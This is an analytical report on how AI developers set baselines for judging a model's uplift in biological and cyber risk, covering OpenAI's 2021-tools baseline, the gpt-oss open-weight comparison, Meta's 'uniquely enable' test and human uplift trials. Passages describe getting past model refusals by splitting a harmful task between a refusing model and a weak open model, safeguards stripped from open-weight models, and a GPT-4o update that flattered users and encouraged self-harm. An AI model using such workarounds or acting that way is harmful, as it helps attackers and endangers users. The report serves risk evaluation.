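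A second explanation is that OpenAI names a comparison year mostly for thresholds that test how much a model helps people, and omits it for thresholds that test what a model can do alone. This fits High in biology, High in self-improvement and the April 2025 cyber thresholds. It fits Critical in biology less well, since that threshold partly concerns help to experts but has no year. It fails for Critical in self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research but still measures partly against 2024. It also fails for the 2026 cyber tier, which concerns help to small organisations but has no year.

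I think the difference between the targets better explains the case of cyberattacks. Software changes constantly, and defenders repair the flaws that old tools exploit. An attacker with the tools of 2021 would do badly against the systems of 2026 partly because those tools are out of date, so measuring a new model against them would exaggerate what it adds. OpenAI describes the harm at the High level as upsetting the *current* balance between attack and defence, which a comparison with 2021 would not capture. The known biological threats in OpenAI's threshold change much more slowly, though medicine and disease surveillance have changed since 2021.

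OpenAI may have chosen 2024 as the baseline simply because it was the last full year before the company wrote the threshold. OpenAI wants early warning that AI research is beginning to accelerate, so the natural comparison is the pace of research just before the threshold existed.

A fixed baseline year also means that rivals' releases don't affect whether OpenAI judges a model dangerous. A separate provision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

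OpenAI's choice of 2021 over a more recent year made little difference in April 2025, though it began to matter a few months later. OpenAI wrote that April that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. If so, the AI of 2024 gave a novice little more than the tools of 2021 did, and a 2024 baseline would have led to nearly the same conclusions.

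### Models at the High level since July 2025

The main argument for a baseline tied to a fixed date is that it stays the same as AI tools spread. An amount of help that is dangerous relative to 2021 is still dangerous by that measure after ten more companies offer it. A company can also predict when it will reach the threshold, because it needs to forecast only its own models. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when executives said they expected upcoming models to reach High in biology and the company described its work on safeguards and outside testing.

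OpenAI first treated a launch as High in biology and chemistry on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. It also turned on the associated safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary.

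When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning model as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". The evaluators had to compare both models with the tools of 2021, so the existence of ChatGPT agent did not reduce the uplift attributed to GPT-5. With a moving baseline, they could have counted ChatGPT agent among the existing tools and measured only what GPT-5 added, which might have been very little.

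Later models stayed at this level. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model available to approved organisations, OpenAI reported that the evaluations "met our threshold for High capability", firmer language than it used for ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were also High. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported the same for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. GPT-Rosalind-6 followed on 30 October.

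This record is consistent with the argument for a fixed date, but it doesn't prove that the date affected OpenAI's decisions. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger might have made the same decisions with another baseline. OpenAI also bases its decisions partly on fixed test thresholds, which don't change over time either.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only the limits on what it answers and who can use it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI tested both models' knowledge of biological risks, with 80% as the indicative mark for High. Each model answered every question 32 times, and OpenAI scored its most frequent answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and refused 9.4% of the questions, while Astra got 63.3% right and refused 29.2%. OpenAI then counted refusals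 as correct, to estimate the knowledge that safety training might hide, and GPT-Rosalind-6 rose to 85.0%. After this adjustment, it passed the High mark on three of four evaluations.

The calculation includes no results from novices using the tools of 2021. A score of 80% on a knowledge test may be good evidence of capability, but it does not measure how much better a person would do with the model than with a 2021 search engine. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its governance framework. Its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it, so the final decision also draws on expert judgement and other evidence. The comparison with 2021 tools is part of that judgement.

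### The cost of a threshold that stays crossed

A fixed date is attractive because it keeps the threshold stable, but that stability also makes the threshold less informative over time. Once every leading model is rated High, the rating no longer distinguishes models that provide a little uplift from those that provide a great deal. The only higher level is Critical, which none of these models has reached in biology. The old threshold is still useful for keeping safeguards on, but it's a poor guide to which new release deserves more concern.

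Safeguards also burden legitimate users. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-6 to refuse less, but it requires customers to show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who has access. Some of Astra's refusals on the risk test were surely justified, since the questions concerned biological risk. But if the same help becomes freely available elsewhere, a 2021 baseline will keep requiring restrictions that protect less than they did. A supporter of the fixed date can reply that a company should not escape its obligations because others behaved worse. That is a sound rule for how companies should behave, but it doesn't show that the restrictions still prevent harm.

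### Reconstructing 2021

Researchers cannot recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers. Archives preserve many old pages but not the search engine that ranked them, and some sites have disappeared. Today's web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so volunteers who promise not to use a chatbot may still read chatbot output.

The volunteers have changed as well. A student with a basic technical background in 2026 has probably spent years asking AI systems to explain coursework. That student keeps what they learned even without a chatbot during an experiment, so they aren't equivalent to a novice in 2021.

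Science has also advanced without AI since 2021. Laboratory equipment has improved, prices have fallen and researchers have published new methods. The 2021 baseline excludes this progress as well as chatbots. A model can therefore score well by repeating something from a 2024 paper that anyone can now read, even though it may add nothing to what an ordinary search would find today.

These problems push the measured uplift in different directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that novices succeed at a harmless stand-in task:

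- 10% of the time in 2021, with the tools of that year
- 14% of the time with today's tools, if they had never used AI
- 18% of the time in a present-day control group that has learned from AI
- 30% of the time with the new model

Under OpenAI's wording, the uplift is 20 points, from 10% to 30%. Four of those points, from 10% to 14%, come from progress unrelated to AI, so AI as a whole accounts for 16. An experiment today would measure 12. To correct that figure upwards, an evaluator would need to know the 10% and the 14%, which nobody can now observe.

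Matching tools is difficult even between AI models tested weeks apart. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, evaluated Astra with web search and the comparison models without it. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of Astra's scores from 61.6% to 59.2% for this reason. The error was small and easy to repair because SecureBio could rerun the test or use other results, which nobody can do for a 2021 control group.

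Even a perfect reconstruction of the tools of 2021 would include some AI. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a large database of predictions. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. "Tools available in 2021" could therefore include or exclude these systems, depending on whether the baseline describes January or December.

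The AI tools available in 2021 probably matter little for a novice trying to make a known threat. GPT-3 was unreliable, and a protein-structure program mostly helps people who already know what to use it for. These tools would matter more for an expert working on something new, but OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers that case, has no tool baseline. The 2021 date is better understood as excluding capable general-purpose chatbots rather than all AI.

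### Whether the date survived 2026

The framework came under strain in August 2026 over cyberattacks, not biology. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework to unify safeguards across training and deployment and better reflect future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, already under way, of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI added the 2021 baseline later, in the framework's second version, in April 2025.

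OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 version by early December 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to that version when it declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing levels in November, when it gave a specialised hacking model the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The reasons OpenAI gave for the rewrite concern monitoring, security and the alignment of models during training. They don't require a change to the biology baseline, but OpenAI could still change it.

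The middle CBRN tier of OpenAI's governance framework repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for biology and chemistry, including unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But its example is a model that provides information a non-specialist would struggle to find on the "open internet or manuals", and the example gives no year. An evaluator could follow the example and compare the model with today's internet, or follow the definition and try to reconstruct what was available in 2021. OpenAI uses the governance framework to meet its obligations under Californian and European AI law, so changing only the Preparedness Framework would leave the 2021 baseline in force there.

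## Do earlier models and open-weight models count as tools already available?

OpenAI's High threshold in biology leaves today's chatbots out of the baseline. In August 2025, however, a few weeks after it first treated a model as High, OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b, which it was about to release with open weights, with open-weight models that were already available. The comparison helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead with the release, so in effect the company made existing open-weight models part of the baseline.

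### Reasons for and against counting them

The main reason to count open-weight models is that nobody can take them back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and their copies will keep working whatever OpenAI decides. Users can also switch off any filters that come with an open-weight model.

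A baseline meant to describe a real attacker in 2026 therefore has to include these models. If a new model gives attackers no more help than these models do, withholding it won't make an attack less likely, but it will deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

The argument is weaker for earlier closed models. An attacker can reach them only through the developer's service, and the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts or retire the model. An evaluator who counts a closed model should therefore count the public version, with its refusals, and only while the developer still offers it.

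The main argument against counting existing models is that the comparison then doesn't show how much AI as a whole has added. The invented novices from earlier succeed 10% of the time with no AI, 37% with the best open-weight model and 40% with the new model. The new model adds 3 percentage points over the open-weight model, while AI as a whole adds 30. If every company counts the others' models as existing tools, each can truthfully report a gain of a few points, and no assessment includes the other 27. Some of those 27 may come from a developer that never assessed its model.

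Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A company choosing whether to release one model needs the 3, because that is all its choice can change. A government deciding how much to spend on disease surveillance needs the 30. The 3 is misleading when a company uses it as evidence that the danger is low.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

The fullest public example of counting existing models is the study OpenAI's researchers carried out before releasing gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Because a determined attacker could modify the model, they tested modified versions as well as the one OpenAI planned to publish. They played the part of an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to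 build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's tendency to refuse, gave one copy extra training in biology and another in cybersecurity, and tested the results.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an adversary could raise the model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The High level is a fixed standard, at least in principle, but the answer to the second question depends on which open models exist at the time of release.

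The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Wallace and colleagues also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appeared to combine DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, to estimate how much browsing would help an open model. The closed comparison model was a version of OpenAI's own o3 that does not refuse requests and that no outsider has. The researchers used it as an upper limit on what an attacker could extract from the public o3 by getting round its safeguards. Where they could, they also compared the models with PhD biologists.

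OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that scored below o3 was presumably below High too. The comparison with o3 was therefore mostly a check against that fixed threshold, and only the open-weight models represented tools attackers already had.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120b after the extra training.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
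|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that biologists usually gain only from practice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
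| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. Both it and o3 scored below experts on the two protocol tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

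They gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, and acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of the other open models. This makes the finding that gpt-oss adds little more convincing, because the same training might have brought DeepSeek R1 level with it. It explains less of gpt-oss's lead on unpublished protocols, where even the version without the extra training did significantly better than the other open models.

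For cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the study does not estimate how much gpt-oss added to what existing open-weight models could already do. This mattered little in August 2025, when none of the models could complete a simulated attack unaided. A similar study today would need to compare against existing open-weight models, because they have since become much better at such attacks.

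The set of comparison models changed while OpenAI was still testing. At first OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1-0528, as did SecureBio, the non-profit that ran the outside biology tests. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally performed better than DeepSeek. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates the July version of Qwen 3 Thinking to 25 July, so the case that gpt-oss added little relied partly on a model that came out eleven days before gpt-oss.

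### How "net new harm" entered the release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after the extra training. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release it, but they did not present their study as a final verdict on the risk.

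They also say they gave the comparison with existing technologies more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a company can do very little about an open-weight model after publishing it. What matters, then, is how much the model changes the capabilities people already have. But this is also a reason for caution. If open-weight models belong in the baseline because nobody can recall them, then gpt-oss became a permanent part of everyone else's baseline when OpenAI released it.

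When the study appeared at a machine-learning conference the following year, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote that they believed the "net new harm" from the release was limited. Here "net new" means new relative to models that people could download in the summer of 2025, which differs from the "net new" criterion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that helps a novice do something impossible without frontier AI could count towards a net new danger under the framework, yet add no net new harm in the study's sense because DeepSeek R1 gave the same help.

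Wallace and colleagues compared models' test scores, but equal scores imply equal harm only if attackers would use either model equally well. They acknowledge that models may differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run or modify and how often they invent facts. They also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could gradually reach High without any one of them making a large difference.

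### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

The independent review had a narrow scope. According to METR (2025), OpenAI accepted only recommendations about better testing for catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not examine whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

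METR made 17 of the recommendations, 6 of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had dealt with five of the urgent ones and only partly with the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. That request was important because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so a model's rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which covered errors in published protocols.

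OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology before testing, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that the modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below High. If o3 was only just below High, the modified model's lower scores are much less reassuring than they seem.

### Tools that exist and tools the actor can use

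An open-weight model can exist without being a tool that a particular attacker has. The attacker may never have heard of it, may lack the hardware to run it, or may already use something else. An evaluator who adds the model to the baseline at its full test score assumes that none of this matters.

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which the existence of one risky model would make a second, equally capable model harmless. They developed these conditions to examine companies that lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the same conditions determine whether the baseline should include an open-weight model's full capabilities.

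- **Awareness.** Bad actors have to know about the existing model and what it can do. Williams and colleagues consider this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. An attacker may simply use the most famous model, even if a more obscure one would be more helpful.
- **Low switching costs.** Bad actors have to be able to move to the existing model easily. This is also questionable in their view. The costs are probably low in most cases, but moving from a closed model, which runs in a web page, to an open one can take computing power and technical skill.
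- **No benefit from combining models.** Having both models must be no more useful than having one. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold.

The invented novices show how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose the new model is a well-known app that every novice would use, and that only 30% of novices would find the open-weight model and get it running. Without the new app, 30% of them succeed at the 37% rate and the other 70% at the 10% rate, for an average of about 18%. The new model then adds 22 points instead of 3. With the earlier cut-off of 10 points, the new model stays below the threshold only if at least three-quarters of novices would otherwise use the open-weight model. Benchmark scores don't measure that share.

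One objection is that the average novice is the wrong person to consider, because someone seriously planning a mass killing will search harder than a volunteer and is more likely to find the open-weight model. That is a good reason to count open-weight models fully for a well-funded group with technical staff. It is less convincing for people with only basic training, whom many of the weapons thresholds concern, because being motivated doesn't make them more skilled.

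Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle to running open-weight models. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger one needs a single specialised processor with 80 gigabytes. According to Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier AI within a year. For an attacker working at home, the baseline may therefore trail the best open-weight model by some months.

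Novices also don't need to modify a model themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and many are available to download. The adversary in OpenAI's study had millions of dollars, but a novice could later use a model that such an adversary published. METR noted that OpenAI's threat model left out a related case, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the new weights publicly.

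### What combining models adds

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the evidence against the third condition. It starts from the premise that strong models refuse harmful requests, while weak open-weight models comply but do the work badly. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless in itself, which a strong model will do, so an attacker with both models can divide the work between them.

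In one experiment, the researchers asked for 300 working pieces of code, each containing a particular security flaw. On their own, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, succeeded 0% of the time because it refused, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The researchers also had each model do both parts of the split task itself, to check that the gain did not come just from splitting it, and Llama 2 70B rose only to 3%.

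Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded on 25% of tasks alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus, and it gained nothing from Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. GPT-4 judged all the results and Claude had written the tasks, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but modest grading errors can't explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The models are also several generations old. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose as either model in the pair got better, and they expected the problem to grow.

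The experiment shows that comparing models side by side can miss uplift, which comes from adding the new model to the tools an attacker already has. Adding the closed model Claude 3 Opus to the open-weight model Llama 2 70B raises success from about 3% to 43%, an uplift of 40 points. A side-by-side comparison would show 3% for Llama and 0% for Claude, and an evaluator would conclude that the new model added nothing. Counting open-weight models as existing tools can therefore increase the measured uplift of a carefully safeguarded model, if the evaluator assumes the attacker can use both.

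OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models side by side. An outside reviewer urgently recommended also calculating the combined performance of open and closed models, using the open model's answer wherever the closed one refused. OpenAI declined because closed models already answered nearly all of its biology questions. Most of those questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so there were few refusals for an open model to fill in. That is a fair reason to skip the calculation on these tests, but it also means they cannot measure the benefit of combining models on a real harmful task.

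### Meta's test and the problem of two equal models

Meta reserves its most serious tier for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's definition, that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model", and say Meta does not make clear how it applies this test.

If two companies have each built a model that would let a novice carry out the scenario, and the models are equally good and equally easy to obtain, neither model reaches Meta's most serious tier. The novice could use either model if the other were unavailable, so the scenario does not depend on either one alone, although it would be impossible if both were gone.

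The outcome also depends on timing. If model A comes out in January and a comparable model B comes out in March, A is uniquely enabling for only two months, even though what it lets people do hasn't changed. Meta's strictest requirements would apply to the company that built A but not to the one that copied it. The wording also doesn't require the alternative to come from another company. If Meta had released A itself with open weights, its own model B would avoid those requirements too.

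Meta's test is still a reasonable guide to one narrow decision, whether to withhold model A when model B is already on thousands of private computers. Withholding A will not prevent the scenario in that case, so a rule requiring it would impose a burden for no benefit. The reasoning fails when neither company has released its model yet. Each can point to the other's plans and go ahead, and together they create a danger that one company could have prevented by holding back only if the other had held back too.

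Meta's test gives the opposite result when models work in combination. In the experiment with Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, success mostly disappears if either model is missing, so each is close to necessary. The test would count both models in this case, whereas it counts neither when either one is enough alone. This is backwards for preventing attacks, because it is easier to deny an attacker one of two necessary tools than two tools that each work alone.

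Williams and colleagues compare the case of several sufficient models with liability for asbestos. In their example, a worker develops mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, since at least four of the five would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold every owner liable. They set aside the usual question of whether the harm would have happened without that defendant's conduct, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an injury that all the owners helped cause.

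The comparison is useful, but the two cases differ. All five mines exposed the worker, whereas an attacker might use only one of several available models, and the developers of the others would have contributed nothing to that attack. The asbestos rule also assigns responsibility after harm has happened, while a capability threshold is used to make a decision beforehand. In both cases, though, "it would have happened anyway" can be true of every company separately and still be a poor excuse for all of them together. Williams and colleagues raise the issue as a legal risk for companies and do not claim a full legal analysis.

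### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models count as existing tools, the uplift from a new closed model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. Researchers usually express this lag as the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

| Published | Measured by | What the figure covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
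| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, averaged across many tests | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | The same index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity, two kinds of test | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning, one test on furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, an index of several tests | 6 to 7 months |

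The most detailed of these studies is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The strongest open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks that each tested a specific skill, it matched closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against a whole network, it matched a closed model from just under seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

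Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months, for the newer GLM-5.3, does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

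A lag in months can be a misleading measure of uplift, because four months can mean a small or a very large difference in ability, depending on how quickly closed models improve. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were all released before then.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, jointly with AISI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American closed models averaged 28.5. The results are preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders, but they suggest that a new closed model could still greatly help an attacker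 who already had the best open-weight model.

In cybersecurity, switching to an open-weight model may save the attacker money. AISI estimated that one long run of its network test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals hardly slowed the tests of the open models.

None of the figures covers biology, where the choice of baseline has mattered most for company thresholds. The gpt-oss study allows a very rough estimate. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss matched o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But this was a single model, experts had given it extra training, and it did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests.

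By the end of October 2026, more than 15 months had passed since OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, about twice the longest recent lag in the table. If the lag in biology resembles the others, open-weight models with similar abilities would already exist, as Wallace and colleagues expected would eventually happen if progress continued. An evaluator who counted them as available tools would be comparing each new model with one that OpenAI might rate High, and the new model could show very little uplift while still being dangerous by the standard of 2021.

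## How do experiments decide what the comparison group may use?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss by comparing models' scores, not by having volunteers try the tasks with and without help. Measuring uplift in people requires a control group, whose participants use only the baseline tools. A policy can refer to "existing resources" without specifying them, but volunteers need to know whether to ignore the AI summary above the search results, whether they may ask questions on a forum, and when to stop.

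### Two trials from January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), one of the earliest large trials, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to a control condition, in which they could use what they already knew and the internet, including scientific databases and search engines. The other half also had GPT-4. This control condition matches the beta version of OpenAI's framework from the previous month, which compared models with existing resources such as the internet.

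Participants worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, and completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. With only 100 participants, the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI called the result at most a mild uplift and was unsure how large an increase would be meaningful.

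The experts used a research version of GPT-4, unavailable to the public, that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Part of the difference between the experts' and students' gains may therefore come from the model rather than from expertise. GPT-4 also had no browsing or data-analysis tools, which probably made it less helpful.

Participants' search histories showed that relevant published material was easier to find than OpenAI had expected, so the control group was well equipped and the model could add less. Participants had five hours, less than an attacker would have, but only 2 of the 100 failed to finish, and the median time was about three hours. AI in ordinary search was barely a problem at the time, because Google did not start showing AI summaries to American users in general until May 2024.

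The same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a red-team study in which teams played the part of attackers. The teams wrote attack plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and expert judges scored how viable the plans were. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, far more than OpenAI's volunteers had. According to the review of past trials by Vaccaro and colleagues, there were 15 teams, with four to six in each condition, and the teams with a model scored 0.94 times as high as the teams without one, a difference that was not significant. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of an attack.

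With so few teams, one good team can move the average. The training company AI CERTs reports that judges used a nine-point scale and that plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. If a condition has five teams, a single team that scores two points higher raises the condition's average by 0.4, which is more than that difference. AI CERTs also reports that the best-scoring plan came from a team focused on getting round models' refusals. Other teams complained that the models refused requests or gave vague and inaccurate answers. OpenAI had given its experts a model that did not refuse, and it listed that choice among the possible reasons its conclusion was less reassuring than RAND's.

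### Anthropic's trials since 2025

Anthropic has run several trials in which the control group has no AI, and some also include groups that use older Claude models. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the published uplift ratios.

| Published | Task | Uplift ratio for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.1 |
| May 2025 | Drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon | Claude Opus 4 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 1.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5 |
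| November 2025 | Reconstructing a virus | Claude Opus 4.5 1.97, Claude Opus 4 1.82, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.32 |

In the May 2025 trial, only Claude Opus 4's result was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic's trials as one factor in the company's decision to apply ASL-3 protections to that model.

When a trial includes an older model, a reader can calculate a new model's uplift over that model as well as over having no AI. If all the groups in the November trial share one control group, dividing one model's uplift ratio by another's cancels out the control score. People's scores were 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with no AI, and 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4. Dividing 1.97 by 1.82 gives 1.08, so Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by only about 8% compared with Claude Opus 4. Compared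 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is about 49%. A company could describe any of these figures as the uplift from its new model.

Retesting an older model also serves as a check on the control group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 in its own trial but a non-significant 1.5 in the next, on what Vaccaro and colleagues describe as the same task. The model presumably didn't get worse, so the second control group may have been more able or better at searching, or the difference may be noise from small groups. Comparing Claude Opus 4's 2.5 with the older model's original 2.1 would suggest an improvement of a fifth, whereas the groups tested together differ by two-thirds.

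The groups are often very small. Two other Anthropic trials in the review had 8 and 10 people per condition, and neither found a significant effect. If 2 of 8 people succeed without a model and 5 of 8 succeed with it, the success rate is 2.5 times as high. But even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Small trials can still sometimes reach significance, partly because scores on a scale contain more information than a count of successes.

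The review also lists two trials by Meta. One asked people to plan chemical or biological attacks, and the other gave 62 volunteers from the company a hacking challenge. Neither found a significant effect, and Meta published no data from either.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

People who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested hands-on skill in a small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a routine exercise with harmless bacteria, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet.

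*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

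The control group's rules are the most detailed that anyone has published for such a trial.

| Resource | Control group |
|---|---|
| Websites, including YouTube and Wikipedia | Allowed |
| Search engines and image search | Allowed |
| Scientific databases, online courses and textbooks | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums and social media | Reading only |
| Chat rooms, messaging apps and email | Blocked |
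| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | Blocked |
| Studying the tasks outside the sessions | Forbidden |

The researchers supplied the laptops and phones that participants worked on. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked the forbidden services, and tracking software recorded what people used. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and staff assessed the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

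Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a novice who learns without outside help, so nobody in either group could contact other people, whether by posting a question or writing to an expert. For a real novice, asking a stranger on a forum is probably the closest substitute for asking a chatbot. The ban removes this substitute for the control group while the other group can still ask its chatbot, which would tend to make the model look more useful than it is to someone who can ask other people.

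The participants tried five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three central tasks.

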